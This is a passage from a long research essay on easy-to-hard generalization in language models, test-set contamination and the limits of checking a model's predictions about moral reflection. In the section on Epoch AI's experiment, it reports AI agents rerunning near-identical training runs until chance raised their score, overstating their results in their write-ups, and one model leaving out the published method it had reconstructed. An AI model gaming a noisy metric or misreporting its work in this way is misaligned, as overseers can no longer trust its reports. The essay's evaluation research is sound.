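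$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If its ability is two units above the difficulty, it has an 88% chance, and if it is two units below, a 12% chance. The estimates are the values that best fit the whole record of right and wrong answers. They were very stable: using only a quarter of the models produced almost exactly the same ranking of questions.

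Kordi and colleagues sorted each set into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They finetuned seven Llama and Qwen models on one bin at a time and measured how accuracy changed on the other nine. Mostly, only neighboring bins improved. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly from about the middle of the scale. When the training and test bins were far apart, finetuning sometimes made a model worse than before. Transfer from hard questions to easy ones was also limited.

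The two sets of experiments differ in more than the measure of difficulty, so these results don't necessarily refute Hase and colleagues, although Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier work may have overestimated the effect. Hase and colleagues mostly used base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Kordi and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, so much of the elicitation may have happened before the experiment began. On ARC, for example, they found almost no change after training on *any* bin, which could mean that nothing transfers or that there was nothing left to gain. They also changed all of the models' weights over five passes through the data, which can damage existing abilities in a way that ten examples in a prompt cannot. Finally, they measured the change in accuracy, whereas SGR measures the share of a gap that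 is recovered, so an experiment can have a high SGR and a tiny improvement.

Their comparison of human and model difficulty doesn't depend on any of this finetuning. On most question sets, the human measures correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8k. Some correlations were negative, such as −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro.

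Two of their examples show how large the mismatch can be. A third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The answer is that it speeds up, but the question was in the hardest bin, and both Llama3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A postgraduate question in the easiest bin asks for a distinctive feature of high power impulse magnetron sputtering, a way of depositing thin films. Few people have heard of the technique, but the correct answer, that it uses short, intense pulses of plasma, is roughly the first thing any description of it would mention.

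Hase and colleagues did find that average accuracy falls as questions get harder for people. The two findings are compatible, since a group of questions can be harder on average even when grade level poorly predicts how hard any particular question is. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in the grading of children's short answers. Language models did not reliably grade badly on the questions that human graders disagreed about.

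### What is common in text

A question that is hard for people because the answer takes years of schooling to learn can still be easy for a model if the answer appears hundreds of times in the textbooks, lecture notes and exam sites it was trained on.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured this effect with nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is entirely public. They searched the text for documents that answer each of about 14,000 factual questions. The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate when over 50 documents contained the answer as when only one to five did. On questions whose answers the search did not find, one of these models got 0.8% right on one question set and 1.5% on the other. The smallest models answered almost nothing correctly, however common the answer was, so a model also needs enough capacity to store the text it is trained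 on. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models answer questions about a person or thing more accurately when its name is more frequent in their training data. Both results concern factual recall, which is not enough to solve a multi-step word problem, though it may be if the training data contained the solution.

When a model is given high-school questions and then answers college questions, the college questions are harder for people but may be no harder for the model, because college material was just as common in its pretraining corpus. An easy-to-hard result may therefore not show that the model generalized to problems it finds harder.

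It also suggests another reason why Kordi and colleagues found so little transfer. If many models have memorized the answer to a question, most of them will get it right, and item response theory will classify it as easy. The hardest bins should therefore contain fewer memorized answers than a set of "hard" questions chosen by grade level. If recall accounted for part of the earlier success, sorting by model difficulty would remove some of it. This is only indirect evidence, because the hardest bins also contain questions that models can't answer for other reasons. A few may have wrong answer keys, although Kordi and colleagues found only five of these in the hardest GSM8k bin. They also say they cannot guarantee that their models had never seen the test questions.

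The same problem affects values. People would find it very hard to predict where decades of reflection on abortion would lead, but there is an enormous literature on abortion. The residents of a village might settle a dispute over parking rules in one evening and leave no record of it in any corpus. The outcome of that evening's discussion could be harder for a model to predict. A test that moves from short to long reflection therefore doesn't necessarily move from easy to hard for the model.

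### Replications and replies in 2026

Newer experiments support easy training under some conditions and not others. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on MATH. A model with 1.5 billion weights got 29.0% of level 4 problems right after training on levels 1–3, and 24.9% after training on all five levels. This partly replicates Sun and colleagues' results. But MATH is a public benchmark, and Qwen could complete its problems from memory, so the result does little to settle whether the gain comes from skill.

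The amount of training data seems to explain part of the disagreement. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen models on mathematics problems of different difficulty, measured by the length of the written solution. The best level of difficulty rose with the amount of data. The model can't learn enough from a small number of very hard problems, but as examples are added, easy problems stop helping sooner than harder ones. This fits the success of easy data in Hase and colleagues' experiments, which used at most 160 training examples in their main comparison.

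They also tested a model on artificial word problems, using a program to write the questions and set the exact number of arithmetic operations in each. After training on easy problems, the model improved on easy ones but got worse on harder ones. Because the problems were new, the model had no published answers to recall. It had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might do better. Still, this result is what one would expect if easy-to-hard success often depends on stored knowledge of the hard material.

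Another experiment found transfer, but only of a narrow kind. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained models on small instances of a procedure, such as planning with a few steps, and tested them on larger ones. Every training method helped except plain supervised finetuning, in which a model imitates example solutions. When the researchers kept the procedure but changed how they presented it, the improvement was close to zero or negative. A model that has learned to solve larger instances of a problem may not recognize the same problem in a different form. This matters for long reflection, which may not just be short reflection with more steps, because people who think about a question for decades often end up changing it.

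### When a question has no settled answer

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the elicitation explanation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. If easy examples draw out a general sense of what is true, that sense should still work when the data contain other striking patterns. They tested this with several techniques, some using labeled easy examples and others using no labels. Their easy-to-hard technique was a linear probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to score how true a statement is. They fitted it to comparisons of numbers, such as whether one number is larger than another, then applied it to harder material.

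Canavan and colleagues ran one test on politicians' statements that fact-checkers had rated. They asked for factual accuracy, but the easy-to-hard probe and nearly all the other techniques gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, they mixed solutions to GSM8k problems with political claims about how things ought to be. A good technique would give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the politics, but none did this well. On a measure where 50% means about equal confidence in both kinds of statement, every technique that worked without labels for the test material scored below 60%, including some that were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

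Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture of school mathematics and political claims is artificial, and they did not test ordinary finetuning or measure memorization. But their experiment shows that a technique can pass a test on questions with answer keys and then give equally confident answers to questions of value, where there is no comparable reason to think they are right. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would mainly use these techniques where there are no correct answers to check against.

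## Copies and paraphrases of test questions in training data

Researchers can search a public training corpus for test questions by matching strings of words or by comparing meanings. If the corpus is secret, they have to examine the model instead, for example by testing whether it predicts a question's wording suspiciously well.

### Matching strings of words

Researchers usually search for copied test questions using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13 words, and many later teams have done the same. A program lists every 13-word run in a test question and looks for each one in the training corpus. Some researchers flag a question if it shares a single run with the corpus, while others require 80% of its runs to match.

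These searches usually find very few matches. *FLUX* (2026) compared about 62 million training documents with nine tests, including MMLU and ARC, and removed 243 of the documents. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports matches for under 0.3% of the questions in nine of twelve tests.

Low counts like these don't show that a corpus is clean, since a search for matching 13-word runs can miss paraphrases and can't match questions shorter than 13 words. It also misses translations, and *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) cites evidence that these can still raise scores on the original test.

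Developers rely on this kind of search anyway. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) reviewed what the developers of nine models, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, have disclosed about filtering out test questions. Every method they name compares strings, except that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions filtering by meaning without giving details.

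### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a long list of numbers that summarizes the meaning of a text. A separate model computes it. If one thinks of each list as an arrow, texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. Researchers compare two embeddings, $a$ and $b$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

This is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

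Embeddings can match a question with a paraphrase that shares none of its phrasing, but they also match texts that only share a topic. In the programming tests that Spiesberger and colleagues studied, fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were semantic duplicates, compared with 60–85% of pairs above 0.8. The likely matches therefore need to be checked, and Spiesberger and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash for most of this checking.

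The measured duplicate rate also depends on how many candidate matches are checked for each problem. In CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, checking only the closest match revealed duplicates for 28.4% of the problems, and checking the closest 100 revealed them for 77.5%.

### Testing for familiarity

Membership inference methods estimate from a model's behavior whether a text was in its training data. One of the simplest, Zlib, compares how well the model predicts a text with how much a file-compression program can shrink it. If the model predicts the text easily but the program can't shrink it much, the text may have been in the training data.

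Methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data work poorly. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, so the answers could be checked. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text from the training data than to one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The best methods, including Zlib, averaged 0.68, but Zlib reached only 0.59 on pretraining text. Detection worked best on curated mathematics, such as GSM8K problems. When the two groups of texts also differed in other ways, the AUC of some methods shifted by as much as 0.42. Most of the methods respond to exact wording, so they are also poorly suited to finding paraphrases.

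Weak signals can add up over a whole test. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate the smallest contaminated share of a test, $\alpha$, that a method can reliably detect:

$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of test questions, and $e$ is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. "Reliably" means an 80% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to an $e$ of about 0.32. With 500 questions, about 35% of the test would have to be in the training data before the method could reliably detect it. With 5,000 questions, the share falls to about 11%. The formula is approximate, and Shihab and colleagues found that it gave bad predictions for small samples, but it shows that a negative result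 can be weak evidence that the test questions were absent from the training data. Shihab and colleagues also cite a comparison of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues, in which only 201 of 335 such audits reached the right conclusion.

They also added test questions to a small model's training data in different forms. Exact copies left the strongest trace and paraphrases a weaker one.

### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

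Spiesberger and colleagues ran the most extensive search for semantic duplicates so far, using the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had already filtered that data with 13-grams. They embedded 1% of the pretraining data and all of the finetuning data, then compared both with the questions in four tests.

| Test | Content | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Python tasks for beginners | Semantic duplicates for 100% of tasks |
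| CodeForces | Competitive programming | Semantic duplicates for 77.5% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of puzzles |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | No duplicates |

Another version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, gives 75.9% for CodeForces and 70% for ZebraLogic, though the 70% seems to cover only larger puzzles (grids of 4×4 or more). The copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's training. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, so having copies of about half the test seems to have added at most 4.5 points.

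The figures for programming depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching problem in the corpus is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. These become the same problem if every 0 counts as +1 and every 1 as −1, but a programmer has to notice that. Among the CodeForces pairs the researchers classified, 63% were like this, with different problem statements but the same algorithm. About 27% restated the same problem nearly word for word, in a paraphrase or in another language. For MBPP, the shares were 43% and 30%.

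Most of these "duplicates" are therefore closer to a textbook chapter than to a leaked answer. A few are incorrect. For example, one MBPP task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its match is a C function that evaluates 4/3 as 1 because it uses integer division.

The researchers expect that they missed many duplicates, because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data and their automatic judge missed real duplicates more often than it wrongly flagged other texts as duplicates. The corpus therefore probably contains more related texts than they found, but the share of problems with a real restatement in it may be well below 77.5%.

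### Training on duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much training on duplicates improves test performance. They divided each test in half, finetuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. The training examples included worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5. To make semantic duplicates, they wrote new murder mysteries with the same logic, changed the wording and categories of the logic puzzles, and paraphrased the programming tasks, for which they also wrote alternative solutions. They also used a related test for each domain to see whether any improvement extended beyond the original test.

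| Test and initial score | Trained on | Seen half | Unseen half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0% | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | True Detective: 28.3 → 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 → 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1 → 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 50.1 → 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP, 46.4% | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | HumanEval: 55.3 → 49.2 |
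| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on the half of the mysteries it had never seen, as much as on the half it had seen, so memorized answers can't explain the result. The researchers call this shallow generalization because the improvement extends to rewordings and to other questions of the same type, but not to other tests in the same domain. The model probably learned Claude's way of solving this kind of mystery. Claude scored 91.6% on MuSR, and when the researchers replaced Claude with a weaker teacher that scored 84%, the model reached only about 82%.

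The pattern is less clear on other benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised scores on both halves of the test, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by more than 8 points. The researchers suggest that these puzzles, and Claude's reasoning about them, had become too different from the test. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the tasks the model had seen. Semantic duplicates helped with both halves and also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, by almost 12 points. This result is a counterexample to the claim that the generalization is only shallow, although the programming results are noisy.

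The other two related tests provide weak evidence for that claim. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, so there was little reason to expect practice with logic grids to help. True Detective may be too hard for a 7-billion-parameter model to improve on, since its creators called it challenging even for GPT-4.

Because finetuning only on duplicates is unrealistic, the researchers also mixed 500 semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries into 10,000 finetuning examples, using four duplicates for each mystery in the seen half. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 69.4% on the seen half and 62.4% on the unseen half, while a model trained on clean data scored 52.5% and 51.0%. Two Qwen models also gained 10–11 points on unseen mysteries. When the researchers used exact copies instead, Olmo 3 improved only on the seen half, so paraphrases may help on a wider range of questions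 than exact copies do.

The researchers call the 5% share realistic because MBPP tasks had duplicates at about the same rate. But MBPP tasks are simple and common, and the same search found no duplicates of MuSR. The number of passes also mattered, since Olmo 3 showed no gain after five. The experiment shows that a 5% share of duplicates can raise scores on unseen questions, but duplicates scattered through a pretraining corpus could have quite a different effect.

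### Easy problems and hard problems

CodeForces rates its problems by difficulty, so the researchers could check whether duplicates were equally common at every level. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* reports that easier problems were statistically more likely to have duplicates. The other version of the paper concludes that difficulty "does not play a big role". Both can be right if the trend is real but small. Such a trend would make sense, because thousands of people have independently written a function that picks out the even numbers in a list, while far fewer have written about any particular hard contest problem.

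If the corpus also contains fewer answers to the hard questions on other tests, contamination is a weaker explanation of easy-to-hard generalization. Leakage should then inflate scores less on hard questions, and a model that does well on them is more likely to be using a skill.

If difficulty makes little difference to how often CodeForces problems have duplicates, most of the hard ones must have them too. On ZebraLogic, the larger puzzles, which are generally harder, had more copies. Duplicates that people write independently may be rarer for hard questions, but a developer who includes the test itself in the training data includes its hard questions too.

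Shallow generalization could also raise scores on hard problems that have no duplicates in the training data. If duplicates of some murder mysteries help a model solve others, duplicates of easy programming problems might help it solve hard ones. A search for copies of the hard problems would find nothing, even though the easy duplicates had raised the scores on them. This would be real learning, but it might only work for questions of a familiar type. Spiesberger and colleagues did not divide their tests by difficulty, so the size of this effect is unknown. Training a model on duplicates of only the easiest problems and testing it on the hardest would measure it. Kordi and colleagues found that training mostly helps with questions of similar difficulty, which suggests that the effect would be modest.

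### Known numbers of copies

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how many copies of a test set must be in the training data before a model's score rises, which a search of the data cannot determine. They pretrained small models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions.

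With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved about as many problems as models trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to near its maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. The researchers consider it possible that the copies' share of the training text matters more than their number. If so, 100 copies would have much less effect in a modern corpus of trillions of words.

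Copies affected the models' predictions well before they affected accuracy. The researchers measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts the next word or word fragment badly, and fitted this formula for each number of copies $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}(C,R)=E(R)+C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

$C$ is the amount of computation used in pretraining. As $C$ grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. $E$ fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316, which roughly means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 3% to 97%. A single copy brought the loss of almost all the models below 3.594. According to the formula, no amount of training on clean text could do that, although this assumes that a trend in very small models continues forever.

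The improvement came entirely from memorization. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, regardless of the number of copies. The 20-point improvement on unseen mysteries seems to conflict with this result, but Olmo 3 could already solve two-thirds of the mysteries, and its training examples included careful reasoning by a stronger model. The models in the MATH experiment could solve almost nothing without copies, so they had little ability to build on.

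The randomness with which language models usually choose each word also disrupted memorization. Raising temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and about 2 in the others. Accuracy fell most on long solutions, since one wrong word can make the rest wrong. Hard problems tend to have long solutions, so recall of complete solutions should fail on those problems first. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that harder tests need more copies for the same gain, but they haven't tested this. Neither point matters much for multiple-choice tests such as ARC and MMLU, where a model only has to remember which option is correct.

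The researchers finetuned their small models on MATH's separate training problems. This reduced the loss on the test when pretraining had included fewer than 10 copies of it. With more than 10 copies, finetuning increased the loss because the models forgot some of what they had memorized. For small models, this is evidence against the idea that finetuning brings out memorized answers, which is how contamination would inflate SGR.

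### Duplicates of a moral judgment

Two programming problems count as duplicates if solving one solves the other, and a programmer can check this by running the code. Moral questions have no such test, and the definition of a duplicate isn't settled either: it could be a text that states the same position or one that makes the same argument.

Searching the training data for a position is easy but not very informative. Suppose a model predicts that people would oppose factory farming after long reflection. A large corpus almost certainly contains both that view and the opposite one, so a search would find a match whichever view the model predicted. Researchers could learn more by counting how often each position appears and checking whether the model just gives the most common one. Embeddings would help them collect the relevant texts, but a human or model judge would have to sort the texts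 by position, because essays for and against factory farming share a topic and may be about equally close to the model's answer.

Duplicate arguments are harder to find. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child should also give money to save distant strangers. A model might apply the same reasoning to people who will live centuries from now. The two texts could differ in topic and share few words, so n-gram and embedding searches might both miss the connection. The largest group of CodeForces duplicates is similar, with the same algorithm but a different problem. A judge could look for shared premises instead, but it would have to decide how similar two arguments must be, and it could not check its decision by running a program.

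Familiarity tests are even less suitable. They might detect that a model has memorized Singer's article, but when thousands of writers have put an argument in their own words, there is no single text to test. The tests would also miss shallow generalization. After training on hundreds of discussions of runaway trolleys, a model might give a sensible verdict on a trolley case that has no duplicate anywhere, without being any better at unfamiliar kinds of moral questions.

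A search of the training corpus can show that a model could have recalled a moral judgment, but finding no match is only weak evidence that the model generalized beyond its training data, particularly if the search covered just 1% of the corpus.

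## Tests on problems whose answers the model could not have read

Researchers can choose problems whose answers could not be in the training corpus, instead of searching the corpus for answers to hard problems. They can train a small model only on easy problems, write new problems after a model's training has ended, or use problems that nobody has solved.

### Training from scratch on easy arithmetic

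In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. These had 14 million weights and no pretraining on human text. The researchers first trained them only on short problems with correct answers, such as sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. In each later round, the current model answered 50,000 problems slightly harder than those it had trained on, and the researchers trained it further on its own answers. They never gave it correct answers to the harder problems.

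A model can be trained on its own answers to progressively harder problems if it gets most answers right one step beyond its training. For example, if a model that has learned 16-digit addition can usually add 17-digit numbers, its answers are good enough to train it on 17 digits, and it can then attempt 18.

| Task | Correct answers supplied for | Result after self-training | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
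| Addition with digits in reverse order | 1–16 digits | Near-perfect up to 100 digits | None |
| Copying or reversing a string of digits | 1–10 digits | Perfect at over 120 digits | None |
| Ordinary addition | 1–10 digits | Over 98% up to 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | Up to 5 × 5 digits | Near-perfect up to 9 × 9 digits | Length and voting |
| Shortest path through a maze | Up to 9 moves | Works up to 30 moves | Voting |

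Addition is easier in reverse order because the model can start with the ones digit, as people do on paper. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from every later position. On ordinary addition and the tasks below it in the table, self-training failed when the researchers kept all the model's answers, because errors from one round caused more errors in the next. After seven rounds without filtering, accuracy on 6 × 6-digit multiplication was only 13.7%.

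The researchers therefore filtered the answers in two ways, neither of which required knowing the correct ones. The first was a length filter, which removed answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch, because models often skipped steps on hard problems. The second was a vote. For multiplication, they trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed on it. On 5 × 6-digit problems, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that passed the vote were right 93.3% of the time. A long multiplication has so many possible wrong answers that four models rarely arrive at the same one.

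So easy-to-hard generalization can occur without pretraining and does not require recall. Longer problems were also harder for the models, whereas Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as grade level, poorly predict which problems are hard for models.

However, the hard problems in these experiments are longer versions of the easy ones, and the same procedure solves both. College physics is not a longer version of high-school physics, so these results don't show that a model could learn it from high-school examples alone.

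The steps also had to be small. Models did badly when both numbers in a multiplication grew by a digit at once, so the researchers lengthened one number at a time. This may partly explain why Liu, Chen and colleagues got the opposite result in 2026. They trained a model on easy artificial word problems in a single stage, and it got worse at harder ones.

### New problems and unpublished research

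Testing a model that has already been pretrained requires new questions. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI introduced GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8k. Some models scored clearly lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while the most capable models scored about the same on both.

A lower score on new problems could also mean that the new problems are harder. Testing a second model that was trained on neither set is one way to check. Suppose the first model scores 80% on problems from before its knowledge cutoff and 65% on later ones, while the second scores 60% and 55%. The later problems then seem to be about 5 points harder, and exposure probably accounts for the other 10 points of the first model's drop.

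Wu and colleagues showed Qwen and Llama only part of each problem, which allows a rough comparison of this kind. Llama did about as badly on the old problems as Qwen did on the new ones, so the old problems were not simply easier to solve from a fragment. But the test gives little evidence about how well Qwen solves new problems when it can read the whole question.

New school problems also resemble thousands of old ones. Research results published after a model's cutoff are a more demanding test. So are later discoveries, when put to vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen historical date. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test of this kind, in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a better way to train language models after pretraining. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO),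 a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting point. But the method slowed training down, and after adjusting for this and leaving out gains from chance, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

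Two newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO when describing its method, but it had searched the code it was given for that name, and Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorization. From the scores alone, Astra would have seemed the best at inventing methods.

Newer models are also generally more capable, so recall may not explain all of Astra's lead. Recall wasn't enough for full success either. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly, and Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when it had the paper's text. Carrying out a known idea was also difficult, so a lack of new ideas can't fully explain the failures of Sol and Fable 5.

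This was one task with one published method as the target. But agents also failed when tested on questions from two unpublished papers, whose authors rejected both of the agents' results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists a lack of creativity and judgment among the agents' current limitations.

### Open problems in mathematics

No corpus contains the answer to a problem that is really open, but recall of an obscure published answer can be mistaken for discovery. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Researchers then pointed out that the model had only presented solutions already in print, some of them in old papers or in other languages, according to Exame's *A estratégia da OpenAI para acelerar a ciência* (2026).

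Contamination doesn't explain the most important results of 2026. One of them is about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to $n^2$ for a list of $n$ numbers. The 3SUM hypothesis said that no method could lower the exponent below 2, and computer scientists used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm that takes time proportional to $n^{1.9992}$. The paper also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. The algorithms have no practical use yet, because their fixed overhead is enormous and the lower 3SUM exponent alone would save less than 2% of the time on a list of a billion numbers.

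An internal Anthropic model found the central algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve cryptographic schemes whose security depends on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found a faster way to solve that problem, producing 16 million tokens (words or word fragments) without further human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the algorithm, and an Anthropic model verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

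The model can't have recalled this result. The literature generally treated 3SUM as a problem that could not be solved much faster, so a model that repeated the most common opinion in its training data would have given the opposite answer.

Most of the techniques, however, were decades old. Known methods convert 3SUM into a problem about multiplying two tables of numbers (matrices), where only a small share of the entries in the product are needed. The obvious options are to compute those entries one by one or compute the whole product. The new algorithm starts from Coppersmith's 1982 method, which is based on an identity Schönhage published in 1981. Coppersmith's method splits the whole product into a branching tree of small multiplications, and the new algorithm skips every branch that none of the needed entries depends on. Many entries share the same small multiplications, so skipping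 branches may not save much. It wouldn't work well with most known identities, but with Schönhage's it saves just enough.

Recombination, which means joining known ideas in a way that no earlier text has, explains much of this result. But the combination was far from routine. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, experts on matrix multiplication, had tried the same general approach with other identities and failed.

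Recombination also played a large part in an earlier success. In 1946, Erdős conjectured roughly how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 with tools from algebraic number theory. As The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* explains, these tools had been standard for decades, but the mathematicians involved considered it far-fetched to use them on this problem. One of them, Thomas Bloom, credits the model with combining "superhuman levels of patience with familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery". Another, Will Sawin, says that the natural way to extend Erdős's construction only gives the old bound again, and that it wasn't obvious to any human why the model's different approach would work.

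In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how waves focus. Waves can concentrate very strongly in one place, but according to the conjecture this lasts only briefly, so the concentration at a typical moment is much weaker than at the worst one. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), the key step was constructing a new auxiliary differential equation. This sounds more like invention than a new use of old tools, though a new equation can be built from familiar parts. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw research data that experts still have to turn into understanding, so it may take time to see how much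 of the proof is new.

A new result can also include recalled passages. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* reports that a passage in an OpenAI document closely resembles part of an uncited ten-year-old paper, and concludes that the paper must have been in the training data. This would affect who deserves credit, but it wouldn't mean that the model had recalled the main result.

These proofs show that a model can go beyond the answers in its corpus, but not how often it does. OpenAI tested the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture on a collection of his problems, and one famous success doesn't show how many attempts failed. Easy-to-hard experiments report accuracy across all the questions in a test. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's prediction about values needs that kind of accuracy figure, because they couldn't tell afterwards which predictions were right.

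### Checking a proof and checking reflection

Models have done much better on open problems in mathematics than on open-ended AI research, probably in large part because mathematical results are easier to check. Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, argues that formal mathematics is ideal for AI to learn in because machines can generate unlimited practice problems and verify the solutions almost perfectly. Checking also helps during the search for a proof, since a model can test each step and drop an approach that fails. In a conversation summarized by OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's Mark Chen discussed how AI can help with lesser-known mathematical problems, especially when verification is strong.

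The agents in Epoch AI's experiment also had a target, but it was a score that varied by chance, and they exploited this by repeating their runs. This would not work with Lean, because resubmitting an invalid proof does not make it valid.

Predictions about what people would conclude after long reflection can't be scored, even noisily. A program can check some parts of moral reasoning, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't check whether people would still accept those premises after decades of thought. The only feedback on that question comes from short reflection.

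The method that Lee and colleagues used for arithmetic might not get around this, because errors could build up over many rounds. Researchers would train a model on the results of a day's deliberation, have it predict the results of two days, train it on those predictions and continue from there. Lee and colleagues needed 84 rounds to get from 16-digit to 100-digit addition. If each round had spoiled 1% of the correct answers and repaired none, only 43% would have been left at the end. Lee and colleagues could see when training was going wrong by comparing their models' answers with the true sums. Researchers could not check predicted deliberation this way, so they would not notice the errors.

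Voting may not help either. It worked for multiplication because wrong answers rarely coincide, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Suppose five models each predict people's eventual view correctly 31% of the time, the average in the multiplication example, and err independently. If researchers keep only the predictions on which at least four models agree, about 6% of those will be correct. Voting improves the result if the models are right more often than not, but researchers would have to know that in advance. Models that learned from largely the same books and websites are also likely to make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than it was for models that differed in their random starting points.

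## Recall, recombination and extrapolation in a model's value judgments

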